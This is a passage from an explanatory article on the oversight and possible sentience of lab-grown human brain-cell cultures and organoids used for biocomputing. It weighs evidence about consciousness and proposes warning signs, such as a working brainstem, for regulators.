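Oversight after the cells leave the donor is less settled. University ethics committees usually review research by their own staff, but customers anywhere can now rent neurons and experiment on them remotely. FinalSpark has connected its platform to a language model that can run experiments on the organoids. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists, and an ethicist attends all of Hartung's laboratory meetings. These arrangements are voluntary, so a less careful company could skip them.

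### Could a culture feel anything?

A being is sentient, in the usual sense, if it can have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Many philosophers think sentience is enough to give a being moral status, meaning that how people treat it matters for its own sake. If a culture could suffer, the cell donor's consent would not make hurting it acceptable.

Most scientists in the field doubt that today's cultures feel anything. Hartung told Spichak that experiments are still very far from producing anything that should concern ethicists. In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research found no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in brain organoids that would justify special review, though it advised researchers to stay alert as organoids become more complex. The DishBrain team used the word "sentience" in a narrow sense, but a group of other researchers still published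 an objection in the same journal.

Lack of structure is a better reason than small size to doubt that a neuron culture can feel. A CL1 can hold up to 800,000 neurons and a honeybee has about a million, and some scientists take seriously the possibility that bees have feelings. But a bee's neurons form an organized brain that controls a body and keeps memories. A flat culture has no pain receptors, no brainstem to keep it awake and no separate regions to exchange information, and what it learns mostly fades within an hour. Organoids have more structure, but their cells resemble those of a developing brain, and they usually lack most of the regions that researchers associate with consciousness.

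The way cultures respond to training is another possible reason for concern, though it is weak evidence of sentience. Cultures receive random pulses after a mistake and seem to change their behavior in response. They would behave roughly this way if the pulses were unpleasant, but also if the pulses disrupted their connections without causing any feeling.

No one can be certain whether a culture of brain cells is conscious, because it can't report any experience and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness even in people. Some theories require information to be shared across a large, organized brain, which would rule out today's cultures. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect each other, so under that theory even simple tissue could have a very small amount.

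The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests in the 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience* that regulators take precautions if an organoid has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Researchers could look for these signs in an experiment, and regulators wouldn't have to settle which theory of sentience is right. But an organoid might become sentient without a brainstem, and this rule would miss it.

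A limit on the number of neurons would be simpler but would have much the same flaw as a limit on operations. The rack in Singapore may contain as many neurons as a frog's brain, but these are split among 20 separate cultures. One well-organized organoid with far fewer neurons could deserve more concern than the whole rack.

The doubts also depend on the cultures staying primitive, but their developers want to make them more complex. Organoids with several brain regions might have lasting memory, and blood vessels would let them grow larger. Most changes that would make living neurons better at computing would also make sentience more plausible. It would therefore be sensible to agree on warning signs, and on who can stop an experiment, before companies have products that depend on more complex tissue.
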